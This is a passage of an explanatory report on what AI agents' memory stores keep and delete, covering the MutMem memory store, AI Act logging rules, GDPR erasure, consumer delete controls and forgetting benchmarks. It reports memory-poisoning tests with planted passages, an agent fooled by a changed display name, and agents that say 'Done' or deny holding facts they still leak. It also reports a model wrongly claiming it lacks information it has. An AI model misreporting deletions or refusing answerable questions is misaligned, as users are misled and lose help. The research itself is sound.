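Another way to protect evidence is to delete nothing from the agent's memory. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) takes this approach almost as far as it can go. It is an unreviewed draft by one independent researcher, who also built the system and ran the tests.

In MutMem, users cannot delete, deactivate or overwrite an individual memory. A correction creates a new version and links it to the old one. What can change is a memory's retrieval weight *w*, a number between 0.1 and 3.0 that affects how often searches return it. The software records +1 when a memory contributes to a good outcome and −1 when it contributes to a bad one. It then updates the weight:

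- *j* = tanh(sum of all recorded outcomes)
- new *w* = *w* × e^(0.2*j*), limited to the range from 0.1 to 3.0

The tanh function squeezes any total to between −1 and 1. A memory that starts at a weight of 1 and has only bad outcomes falls to 0.86 after the first and reaches the floor of 0.1 after the twelfth. It then stays there and remains available to searches. Old outcomes never expire, so 12 good ones would only cancel the 12 bad ones, and the weight would start to rise at the thirteenth.

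A component called the housekeeper signs every change to a memory's weight with a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. The signature covers the memory, its old and new weights, and the customer it belongs to, so an attacker can't reuse it for a different change. In Saidi's tests, the software rejected every kind of unauthorised change attempted and detected deliberate tampering with the database. A typical change took about 5 milliseconds and added roughly 1 kilobyte.

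MutMem also keeps memories that an attacker may have planted. The software labels them as suspect, likely or confirmed poison, and can later mark the suspicion as refuted without erasing the earlier label. The only way to erase a memory is to purge the whole database. A person has to start the purge offline, prove their identity and type an exact confirmation phrase. The software then signs a receipt that lists counts and categories but none of the deleted content.

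To test the labels, Saidi took 100 questions and planted five false passages for each. The software kept all 500 passages and eventually labelled all of them as likely poison. Saidi then compared the same searches with and without the labels:

| Result for 100 questions | Labels ignored | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| A planted passage was among the top five results | 94 | 0 |
| Correct answers with planted passages | 40 | 65 |
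| Correct answers without planted passages | 71 | 68 |

The labels clearly worked on this material, but Saidi had adjusted the detector on the same 100 questions, so the test gives little evidence of how well it would handle new attacks. The detector looks for several passages that share an unusual opening, so it would not label a lone passage as poison on that basis. It wrongly labelled 4 of 18,808 genuine memories.

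One detail of the test supports keeping records. When the first passage of each group arrived, the software had no basis for flagging it. Because the software kept that passage, it could add the label after the others arrived. Saidi argues that deleting a detected attack would also remove the evidence needed to investigate it and to correct a false alarm.

The store was still useful even though it kept everything. On LongMemEval, a standard test of memory over long chat histories, the system answered 459 of 500 questions correctly. But Saidi did not test a version that deletes old memories, so the score doesn't show how keeping them affects accuracy.

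MutMem would have another drawback for Helen. If her travel agent used it, she could lower the weight of her cardiology appointment but could remove it only by destroying everything the agent knows about her trips. The purge also protects evidence poorly. A customer who had used stolen cards and had the authority to start a purge would have a reason to erase everything, and the receipt would show only that a purge took place.

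Storing a planted passage where the agent cannot search it would satisfy Saidi's reasons for keeping it. Investigators could still study the passage, and restore it if the alarm proved false.

### Legal duties to keep records

The law can require a company to keep records even if its software allows them to be deleted. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which include AI for listed uses such as recruitment and AI in certain regulated products. Under the logging rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate.

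Logs for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, must also record when each use started and ended, which database was searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

Further articles set how long companies must keep the logs. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers providers, the companies that develop the systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, particularly laws protecting personal data.

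None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The same regulation also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for parts of the Act, directly order a company under its supervision to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. A company that disobeys can be fined.

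Zhao objects that Article 12 requires logs without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company might therefore comply with a log written only by the agent's own software, which would not help if the software left something out. The rules would probably not cover Helen's travel agent, since booking holidays is unlikely to count as a high-risk use. For ordinary assistants, a court order is the more immediate reason a deleted record might survive.

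### The order to preserve deleted chats

In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the Times argued that the data could contain evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of that evidence.

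Her concern was reasonable, because people who misuse a tool have more reason to delete the record. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 chats infringe copyright, and that users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Of the 892 remaining chats, 10 infringe. An investigator who saw only those 892 would put the rate at 1.1% when it was 2%.

The order covered many people whom nobody had accused of anything. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order applied to users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. It also applied to developers who used OpenAI's models without an agreement that the company would store nothing. Willison (2025) noted that the order included supposedly temporary chats. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for legal or security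 reasons, an exception that few users probably considered when deleting a chat.

OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed. Its duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, and Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that Judge Wang filed an order confirming this on 9 October. Under the agreement between the parties, OpenAI still held data it had already stored, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also continued to preserve the output of certain accounts.

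On 22 October 2025, OpenAI said it still held limited user data from April to September of that year. It said only a small, audited legal and security team could access the data, and that it was not giving the data to the newspaper or the court at that time. This account comes from a party to the lawsuit, though MLex's summary agrees on what OpenAI had to keep.

The later arrangement shows that a court can order retention more narrowly. Preserving only particular accounts protects evidence about those accounts and lets other users' deletions take effect. But someone has to identify the accounts before their records are deleted, and that difficulty led to the broad order.

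### A log that the agent cannot read

OpenAI stored the preserved chats in a separate system, where it could use them only to meet legal obligations. Designers can apply the same separation from the start. They can let Helen delete memories that the agent uses, and keep a restricted audit log that the agent cannot search. The log would hold less information and expire sooner. For the Monday on which she moved her Lisbon flight, the two might look like this:

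| | Agent's memory | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Helen's whole message, including the cardiology appointment and her brother's name | Time, account, booking number, old and new dates, fee, and the permission the agent relied on |
| Who can read it | Helen and the agent | An investigator with a documented reason |
| Who can delete from it | Helen, at any time | Nobody before the expiry date, then software automatically |
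| How long it lasts | Until Helen deletes it | Six months, unless a court orders a longer period |

After Helen deletes her message, the company can still show that the change came from her account, but its log does not contain the reason. Zhao similarly recommends keeping only the fields needed to decide a claim in the second record, and limiting who can access it and how long it is kept.

Technical controls have to keep the agent from reading the log. Ding and colleagues count audit records as part of the lasting state that can shape an agent's future behaviour. If the travel agent could open the log with its file tools, it could still find deleted memories there. The log therefore needs its own access credentials, and the agent should be able to add entries but not read them.

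A shorter log settles fewer disputes. Suppose Helen later insists she asked for Friday. The log shows that the agent moved the flight to Thursday, but nobody can check what she wrote if she has deleted her message. The company could store a fingerprint, or hash, of the message in the log. Helen could then prove exactly what she wrote if she had kept a copy, but the company could not reconstruct the message directly from the hash. Short, predictable texts are still easy to guess. Anyone who suspected that a field contained the name of a medical department could hash every department in a hospital directory and look for a match. Adding a random value before hashing prevents this as long as the value stays secret.

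*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each entry by default, so the company can disclose one event without revealing the rest. *aiAuthZ* makes old content permanently unreadable after a set period but keeps every row. Its fingerprints cover a digest of the content and the decision, not the encrypted text, so the chain can still be verified. *aiAuthZ* concludes that a system can erase someone's data and still keep an unbroken audit history.

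That conclusion is too strong when the remaining row itself contains personal information. A row without message text can still show that Helen's account changed a flight at 9.14 on a Monday, and a series of such rows would reveal when she travels and when her home is empty. The AI Act requires even more personal detail in logs of remote biometric identification, which must identify the people who verified a match and include the input that produced it.

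Investigators most need to detect missing entries, which is also the hardest check to do while protecting privacy. An outside party can help detect altered entries while holding only the log's latest fingerprint, which reveals almost nothing about Helen. To detect a missing entry, the outside party needs its own record of what the agent did. The airline and the bank already have such records, and each can keep them after Helen deletes everything from the travel company's store.

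Sometimes the action itself is sensitive information. If Helen asks the agent to book a taxi to a cardiology clinic, an investigator can use the log to check whether the agent sent her to the right place only if the log includes the destination. But then the company keeps evidence about her health after she has deleted the conversation.

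## Deletion by choice and erasure by duty

Helen can choose whether to delete a conversation with her travel agent. The travel company may have less choice about the records it still holds, because a law can require it to erase records it would rather keep. Deletion is discretionary when whoever has the power to delete can choose whether to do so, and erasure is mandatory when a law, a valid request or a fixed retention rule requires it.

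One deletion can involve both choice and duty. Helen can choose whether to ask the company to erase her data, but once she makes a valid request, the company must not ignore it. The duty to erase can also arise without a request, when a retention limit runs out or when an authority such as a court or a data protection regulator orders the erasure.

The table compares these cases, using European data protection rules for the three duties.

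| | Deletion by choice | Valid request | Retention limit | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Whoever has permission: user, operator or agent | The person the data concern | Nobody; the time runs out | A regulator or court |
| Who may refuse | Whoever has permission can decide not to delete | The company, if a legal exception applies | Nobody, unless another rule requires the record | Nobody, though the company can appeal |
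| What it must cover | Whatever the control covers | All the personal data that the request validly covers | Every record that has reached the limit | Whatever the order specifies |
| By when | Any time | Without undue delay, with an answer usually due within a month | When the period ends | The date in the order |
| Who must prove it | Usually nobody | The company | The company | The company |

The difference in coverage matters most for an agent's memory. If Helen presses "delete" on her March message, the software can remove only that message, leave "Helen is a heart patient" in the store, and still be working as designed. If she instead asks the company to erase what it holds about her health, her request covers the extracted fact and the weekly summary, even if she has never seen them.

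### What the delete buttons do

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all let people delete chats, delete memories, switch memory off and use temporary chats. Journalists have reported three limits on these controls, and the companies' documentation confirms two of them.

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete the memories saved from it. As of late October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants the information gone has to delete both the memory and the chat. OpenAI had already warned users about this in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, its original announcement of the feature.

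OpenAI says it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

The third claim has weaker support. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* reports that switching Gemini's memory off stops it from learning new facts but deletes nothing it has already learned. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in October, tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using information from it. That fits Engadget's account but does not confirm it.

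Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not remove the memory entries made from it, and the same is true of Claude as of November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| Action | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | Separate saved memories stay | Gemini stops using the chat to personalise answers; copies that human reviewers have seen stay for up to three years | Memory entries made from the chat stay |
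| Delete a memory | ChatGPT stops using it in future, but past chats still contain the information | The user edits a summary, and Gemini keeps a history of the changes (Engadget) | The entry goes, and the change affects later conversations |
| Switch memory off | Past chats stay | Existing memories stay (Engadget) | "Pause" keeps the entries unused; "reset" permanently deletes them all |

Deleted chats take time to disappear. OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* describes a further exception to the company's usual 30-day deletion limit for data that it has de-identified. Google says it aims to remove deleted activity from view immediately and then begins to delete it from storage.

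Deleting a chat may delete only some of the content connected to it. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* explains that deleting a Gemini chat also deletes documents and apps created in it with the Canvas tool, but not a public link the user made to share the chat. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a file the user saved separately remains after the chat is deleted.

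Some controls that sound like deletion leave the source in place. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option only makes the program refer to something less often. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information shown in the user's memory summary but not the chats behind it. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from those chats, so a painful subject the user tried to remove could come up again months later.

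ChatGPT has two similar memory switches, and users have to know which one to press. Turning off its use of chat history has the stronger effect, because OpenAI then schedules what ChatGPT has remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. The chats themselves and the saved memories remain.

A connected app adds another copy. As of March 2026, Google told people who wanted Gemini to forget something from a connected app to disconnect the app and delete every chat that contained the information. If they did only one of these, Gemini might still find the information in the app or in a chat. Helen would face the same problem if her travel agent could read the appointment letter in her email.

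### Chats that are never meant to last

A temporary chat avoids some of this work because the program makes no lasting memory of it, but the company still keeps a copy for a while. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* gives a period of up to 30 days, for safety. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* gives a default of 30 days, which some organisations can extend. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats with the user's account for 72 hours.

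A temporary ChatGPT chat can still draw on existing memories, unless the user turns off personalisation before starting it. Claude lets users switch off memory for a single ordinary chat, so that it neither uses its memories in that chat nor adds to them. The chat stays in the user's history, however, and Claude can find it when searching from another chat.

Users have to choose a temporary chat in advance, however, and Helen mentioned her appointment only in passing, when it was too late to choose one. Anthropic's default rule on sensitive topics suits her case better. Claude does not save topics such as health, religion or politics to memory unless a user opts in. It never saves government identity numbers or criminal history, even on request. If a user opts in and later switches the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive entries it has saved.

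This only works if the program recognises what is sensitive. It would probably catch "cardiology", but it might save "prefers refundable fares" without hesitation.

### Controls that the company can change

The companies decide what their buttons do and can change them. Claude's older memory feature wrote a single summary of the user's chats and updated it every 24 hours. When the user deleted a conversation, its content dropped out of the summary. The current feature saves separate topics while the user is chatting, so memories are available sooner and the user can delete one topic at a time, but the entries remain after the user deletes the conversation.

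Anthropic also changed what happens to employees' memory entries when an administrator switches memory off for a whole organisation. At the end of August 2026, it warned that this would permanently delete everybody's entries. By November, the same switch left the entries in place, and Claude could use them again if the administrator switched memory back on. While memory was off, members could not view or delete their entries in their settings.

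The change is justified because one careless click can no longer destroy an entire company's memories, but it also leaves employees unable to delete records about themselves. Under a purely discretionary system, they would have to wait for the administrator to change the setting or agree to help, but the law gives some of them another way to have the records erased.

### The right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK has a largely similar law. Both place most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller of Helen's records is normally the travel company. A firm that only stores the memories for the travel company is a processor and must follow the company's instructions.

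The right has its origin in search engines. In 2014, as Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, recounts, the EU's Court of Justice allowed people to ask a search engine to remove certain results for their names. Article 17 of the GDPR then set out a general right to erasure. A person can use it on any of six grounds:

1. The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it had.
2. The person withdraws consent, and there is no other legal basis for using the data.
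3. The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. Where the purpose is direct marketing, an objection is enough.
4. The controller used the data unlawfully.
5. EU or national law requires the erasure.
6. An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Helen could rely on the first ground for her March message, because the agent has changed the flight and no longer needs the reason. She may have a stronger argument for deleting the note "Helen is a heart patient", because the GDPR forbids using health data unless a special condition applies, such as explicit consent. Mentioning an appointment to move a flight is probably not explicit consent to a lasting medical note. The note is also wrong, so she could demand a correction instead.

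Which ground applies depends partly on the company's legal basis for holding the data. In the EU and the UK, Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature, but relies on its contract with the user or its legitimate interests for much of what it does with the chats. A user who withdraws consent to Memory would therefore have a good claim to have what Gemini has learned about them erased, but would not automatically have a claim to have the chats erased. If switching the feature off counts as withdrawing consent, a company that kept the old memories would need another legal basis for them. Engadget was describing controls then available in the US, where the GDPR does not usually apply.

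Article 17 has exceptions too. A controller can keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, for a legal obligation, for public health, for research and archiving that erasure would seriously impair, or for legal claims. The travel company could therefore keep the invoice for its tax records and the record of the change fee in case of a dispute, but neither reason would cover the cardiology appointment.

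The exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU law or the law of an EU member state. It does not cover a US order to preserve chats, like the one against OpenAI, though the exception for legal claims might apply.

Refusals are common for search results, where people have used this right longest. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its results, and 84% come from private individuals, according to figures Staufer cites. Nearly half concern subjects such as professional life or wrongdoing, for which Google approves between 3.4% and 34.4% of requests, depending on the category. For more sensitive subjects, such as a person's address, ethnicity or sexual orientation, it approves between 48.2% and 96.8%. Google's refusal rates probably overstate how often a company could refuse to erase an agent's memories, because a search result can serve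 the public's interest in information and a memory of why Helen moved her flight does not.

### Deadlines and proof

A controller must erase data without undue delay. It must also tell the person within one month what it has done, or why it refuses and where they can complain. If Helen makes her request on 1 June, the company has until 1 July to answer. If the request is complex or the company has received many, it can extend the deadline by two months, to 1 September, but it must explain the extension to Helen by 1 July.

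OpenAI's 30-day period for deleting a chat roughly matches the usual month. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, which is harder to reconcile with that limit. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers, and the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data. But the text of a chat can still identify its author. A message that names Helen's brother, her flight and the day of her cardiology appointment might identify her.

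The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complied, which is difficult if the software keeps no record of deletions. Anthropic logs when the administrator of an Enterprise organisation switches memory on or off, but not when a member edits a memory. An employer that had to show a regulator when an employee's entry was deleted would need other evidence. It could keep a receipt like MutMem's, which lists what was erased without including the content, and add the date of the request.

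The company has to know who is asking before it acts on a request. A stranger could harm Helen by writing from a similar email address to have her travel history erased, and a deadline makes the company more likely to rush the identity check. The GDPR lets a controller ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about a person's identity. The agent should not make this judgement itself, because a changed display name easily deceived the agent that Shapira and colleagues tested.

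### Inferences and people without accounts

Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, even if it is false or didn't come from that person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning applies to an agent's conclusions about its user. "Helen is a heart patient" is her personal data even though she never said it, and so is the planning habit, as long as the company can connect it with her.

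It is less certain whether she could have the planning habit erased. The habit no longer contains information about her health, and the company could argue that it still needs the habit to serve her. She could reply that the habit rests on information the company had no right to keep. Her argument is weaker if later trips would have led to the same habit anyway. No one could settle the question unless the company knew where the habit came from.

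European regulators disagree about whether trained models contain personal data. According to Staufer, the data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark have argued that a language model's weights do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, says developers cannot always treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous, and must assess whether someone could extract the data by reasonably likely means. There is much less room for dispute about an external memory store, because a text file that contains Helen's name and her medical appointment is personal data under either view.

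Helen's brother Paul has the same right, although he has no account or delete button. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it places no duty on Helen for mentioning him, but the exemption does not cover the travel company. Companies tend to hold data about people like Paul on the basis of legitimate interests, as Google does when a user asks Gemini to summarise an email from a named contact. Paul could object, and the travel company would then have to stop using the sentence about him unless it had compelling reasons not to.

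In practice, Paul has to learn that the record exists, and the company has to find it. If the store contains only "her brother" or a first name, he may have to supply his surname and his relationship to Helen before anyone can identify the entry, which would give the company more information about him than it had before. The company could comply by rewriting the sentence as "someone is driving her", which keeps what Helen needs.

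The right is of little use when no company holds the memories, as with agents that keep them in files on the user's own computer. If Helen ran such an agent purely for private purposes, Paul could only ask her to delete the sentence. He might still have a claim against a model provider that had received and kept it.

### Expiry without a request

Under the GDPR's principle of storage limitation, a controller may keep data that identify someone only as long as its purpose requires. This limit applies even if nobody asks for the data to be deleted. The regulation doesn't set a specific period, so each controller has to choose one and be able to justify it.

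The GDPR's storage limitation principle is easy to evade with an agent's memory, because a company can state a vague purpose for keeping it. If the purpose is "to help Helen book trips", the company can delete her old seat number after the flight, but if it is "to understand Helen better", any record might be useful one day and the company can justify keeping it indefinitely. The GDPR also requires purposes to be specific, and unless regulators enforce that requirement, storage limitation does little to restrict how long agents keep data.

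By default, Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months, but users can change this to 3 or 36 months or switch it off. Because users can override this retention rule, it lies between choice and duty. It helps people who never open the settings, since their chats are deleted automatically. Instructions that a user has asked Gemini to save stay until the user deletes them.

If an organisation using Claude sets its own retention period for chats, the same period generally applies to its members' memories on the newest version of the product, though not to a project's separate memory. Claude deletes any entry that has not been updated within that period, including entries saved before the organisation set it. Deletion continues while a member has memory paused.

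The choice of starting date matters. Suppose the travel company adopts a 90-day limit and Helen sends her message on 2 March. The agent finishes its weekly summary on 8 March and last updates its record of her planning habit on 15 May, when she books Oslo.

| Record | Expires 90 days after its last update | Expires 90 days after Helen's message |
|---|---|---|
| Raw turn | 31 May | 31 May |
| Weekly summary | 6 June | 31 May |
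| Planning habit | 13 August | 31 May |

If the period runs from the last update, each trip restarts it for the planning habit, just as each retrieval does in stores that delete unused memories. If it runs from the original message, everything made from that message disappears on the same day, along with anything the agent has learned from later trips and stored in the same entry. Anthropic notes that Claude may remove part of an entry and keep the rest, which would solve the problem if the software tracked the age and origin of each part.

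Regulators can also order a controller to erase data by a set date. A company that breaches basic data protection principles or a person's rights risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An order can cover records that nobody has asked about. For instance, a regulator might find that a travel company has been making medical notes about thousands of customers, most of whom would never have known what to request.

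### Whether erasure should be compulsory

The main argument for compulsory erasure is that people do not manage what agents remember about them. According to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, Gemini began to learn from past chats by default, and Claude's memory is on by default for individual users. Jarin and colleagues cite research in which users had asked ChatGPT to save only a small fraction of its memory entries. Removing something takes much more effort than letting the program save it. To remove it thoroughly, a ChatGPT user has to check the memory summary, the saved memories, current and archived chats, the file library and any connected apps.

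Even a diligent user can't be sure they have found everything. OpenAI says that the memory summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

Companies also benefit from keeping memories. Memories make an assistant's answers more useful and give users a reason to stay, since they would have to explain everything again to a competitor. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left that setting on. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to delete something nobody has complained about, though this doesn't show bad faith. They can also redesign their controls within months, as Anthropic did, so a right that exists only through a company's own controls is not very secure.

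Another argument concerns people like Paul. However much Helen's settings menu improved, it would not give him control over the sentence about him.

The first argument against a duty to erase is that old or sensitive memories can still be useful. Suppose Helen told the agent three years ago that she has a severe nut allergy, and it has ordered suitable meals ever since. Health data are an obvious candidate for early erasure, but losing this record could put her in danger. A rule based only on age or sensitivity would delete it along with the record of the cardiology appointment.

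Compulsory erasure may also remove things people wanted to keep. When Anthropic moved users from its older memory feature to the new one, it expected some to find things missing, and it let them export their old memories until 9 September 2026. A sensible general rule would be to let users export their memories before each expiry date, so that they still have a copy after the company deletes its own.

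Loss of evidence is a more serious problem, because the person who needs a record may not be the one who asked for its erasure. Article 18 of the GDPR partly addresses this by letting people demand restriction instead of erasure. The controller then keeps the data but may use them only for limited purposes, such as legal claims. If Helen were disputing a refund with the travel company, she could have her messages restricted until the dispute was over. The agent would stop using them, and she would still have her proof. A cardholder whose details someone else had used could ask for the same restriction.

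Whether an expiry rule does more good than harm depends on what it covers. Suppose the travel company has 1,000 customers, and the agent stores 50 records about each. Every customer would want to keep 40 and lose 10. Only one customer in twenty reviews the list, and each of those deletes eight of the 10 unwanted records. Six of the 10 unwanted records concern health or family, but only four of the 40 wanted ones do.

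| Policy | Unwanted records removed, out of 10,000 | Wanted records lost, out of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers delete what they choose | 400 | 0 |
| Everything expires after a year | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Only health and family records expire after a year | 6,000 | 4,000 |

Compared with leaving the work to customers, general expiry removes 9,600 more unwanted records and destroys 40,000 wanted ones. It is worthwhile only if keeping an unwanted record does, on average, more than about four times the harm of losing a wanted one. That may be true of medical details but hardly of seat preferences. The narrower rule is much easier to defend because it deletes only two wanted records for every three unwanted ones.

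The figures are invented, but they show why a single retention period for the whole store is a poor policy. A better policy would keep information about health, family and other people for a short time and ordinary preferences for longer, and customers could still delete anything sooner. The company could ask before erasing a record a customer might still need. If Helen did not reply, it would erase the note about her allergy, and the agent should then ask about dietary requirements at her next booking instead of assuming she has none.

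## What survives when a stored episode is deleted

A duty to erase Helen's medical note protects her only if deletion removes the information. Suppose she types "Please forget about my cardiology appointment" in May, and the travel agent answers "Done". The software may have deleted nothing, because no part of it processed her sentence as a command. Or it may have deleted her March message but kept "Helen is a heart patient", which it had derived from that message.

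An agent can still bring up an appointment after being asked to delete the message that mentioned it, either because the request was ignored or because the software deleted the message but kept a fact extracted from it. A developer can fix the ignored request by connecting it to a delete command. To delete the extracted fact as well, the software needs a record that the fact came from the message.

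### Requests that never reach the store

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEMULA, a test of how agents handle requests to forget that users make in ordinary words. It consists of 50 long conversations between invented users and an assistant, with 135 such requests and 1,742 questions. The memory software reads a conversation turn by turn. The researchers then question the agent in a new session, so every answer has to come from memory.

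An agent that never stored a fact would seem to have forgotten it. To rule this out, the researchers wrote a control version of each conversation, in which small talk of similar length replaces the request to forget and the assistant's confirmation. In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget a medical examination in December 2024. The software gets credit for forgetting only if the agent can give the date in the control version and says it has no such information in the version with the request.

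The six types of request differ in how much they cover. Five of them cover one fact, a pair of facts, everything about the user's finances, everything from around June 2024, or a conclusion the user never stated, such as how long they have lived in their home. In the sixth, the user replaces an old fact with a new one.

The researchers tested six memory systems with up to three language models. For comparison, they also gave two of the models the whole conversation in the prompt. A request passed only if the agent correctly answered every question about it and still answered three questions about unrelated facts. The best system passed two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

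This is a severe standard. An average request comes with about 13 questions, so a system that got each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a quarter of requests. The scores for separate abilities are more informative. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna:

| System | What a typed request can change | Recalls the fact without a request | Forgets it after a request | Still answers unrelated questions |
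|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search over raw turns | Nothing | 76% | 15% | 67% |
| Mem0 | Its model may update or delete facts | 90% | 9% | 80% |
| LightMem | Nothing during the conversation | 93% | 18% | 88% |
| SimpleMem | Only notes on the same stretch of conversation | 93% | 16% | 83% |
| A-MEM | It can rewrite related notes but not delete them | 80% | 33% | 59% |
| LangMem | It can delete notes it has just retrieved | 50% | 38% | 20% |
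| Whole conversation in the prompt | Nothing; the model can only follow the instruction | 84% | 27% | 73% |

Most of these systems cannot delete a memory when a user asks them to in conversation. Plain search stores the request as another turn, so Helen's store would contain both the appointment and her request to forget it. LightMem updates its records offline, after the conversation. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation once and never edits the notes, so a request in May cannot change notes from March.

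Mem0's model can delete a fact on request, but it rarely does. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 forgot none of the single facts that users asked it to forget. LangMem ships with deletion switched off. Even after the researchers switched it on, LangMem could remove only notes that its search had found for the current batch of messages.

Requests to forget a whole category of information, or everything from a certain period, were the hardest to carry out because the software has to find many scattered records. Only LangMem and the models given the whole conversation ever forgot more than 30% of that information. If Helen asked the company to erase everything it held about her health, the company could not rely on any of these systems to do so from her words alone.

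An agent's claim that it no longer has the information is also poor evidence of deletion. The researchers asked about each forgotten fact in five other ways, such as asking indirectly or asking the agent to confirm a guess, and no system resisted more than 36% of these attempts. When asked to replace a fact, every system using the two stronger models gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But no system resisted more than about 31% of attempts to extract the old value.

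BEMULA does not show what happens when someone uses a delete command. Mem0, for example, has one, but the researchers deliberately never called it. They tested research and open-source memory systems but no consumer products, whose developers may have connected typed requests to a delete command. A language model wrote the conversations, and real users may phrase their requests less clearly. However, the models were recent, and a person who checked 100 of the automated judge's verdicts agreed with 98, so neither outdated models nor careless marking explains the result.

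### Deleting or refusing too much

In the same test, LangMem forgot more than the other memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna, but it answered only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts. It had deleted information that nobody had mentioned in a request, such as a user's street address.

Some of that shortfall comes from poor storage. The test gives credit for an unrelated fact only if the agent also recalled it in the control version, and LangMem recalled only half of the target facts there. If it also stored about half of the unrelated facts, it lost roughly 60% of them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem forgot 41% of what users asked it to forget and answered 74% of the unrelated questions, so how selectively LangMem deletes depends heavily on the model that runs it.

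An agent can also refuse too many questions without deleting anything. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the whole conversation in its prompt, it failed 81 of the 150 questions about unrelated facts. In 66 of those failures, it answered that it didn't have the information, although the prompt contained it.

Helen's agent would no longer tell her which seat she prefers, but her appointment would stay in the transcript, and someone else could probably extract it. When the researchers told this model to disregard earlier requests to forget a fact, it withheld the fact in only about a quarter of cases.

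Even a direct command can fail to affect the intended record or affect the wrong one. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, compared thirteen configurations of agent memory on 385 difficult cases. The test software itself issued commands to replace, release or purge a fact, then searched the store and checked the first ten results. A configuration passed if those results included the facts that should remain and none of the text that should have gone.

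Suppose Helen asks for booking 12345 to be deleted, and the store also contains booking 123456 and a note with the first number written as "12-345". The software should delete booking 12345 and the note but keep booking 123456. Yang found that success depended on where in the process a language model is used. LETHE, a store that Yang develops, normally matches words without a model. Mem0 can use a model to sort memories as they arrive. Yang also tried LETHE with a model that reads the deletion command and chooses which records the command covers.

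| Task | LETHE, no model | Mem0, model sorts new memories | LETHE, model chooses what to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one of two identifiers that begin alike | 82% | 0% | 79% |
| Delete an identifier that the store spells differently | 5% | 100% | 92% |
| Delete a name that the store has in another script | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Change one of two facts in a single sentence | 0% | 0% | 78% |
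| All 385 cases | 63% | 44% | 92% |

Word matching can tell similar identifiers apart but misses other spellings of the same identifier. A model that runs only when memories arrive can recognise those spellings, but it runs before anyone has requested a deletion. The model that processes the delete command has both the spellings and the request. It added about two seconds per case, and all 385 cases cost about 17 US cents in total.

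The last task in the table matters for Helen's weekly summary, where one sentence covers her Lisbon flight, the hospital visit and her brother. Software that can only remove whole records must either keep the mention of the hospital visit or delete the flight details with it.

Yang's results on the main test are probably too optimistic. When four outsiders wrote 77 further cases, the systems without a model passed only 28% to 33%. Adding the model raised the scores of two stores by 12 and 18 points, compared with 28 to 30 points on the original cases, so both still failed about half of the new cases or more. For systems that match words, the scoring can make results look worse than they are, because it can mark a correct deletion as a failure, for instance when the deleted identifier is part of a longer one that should stay. Scoring faults accounted for 30% of the 50 LETHE failures that Yang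 checked.

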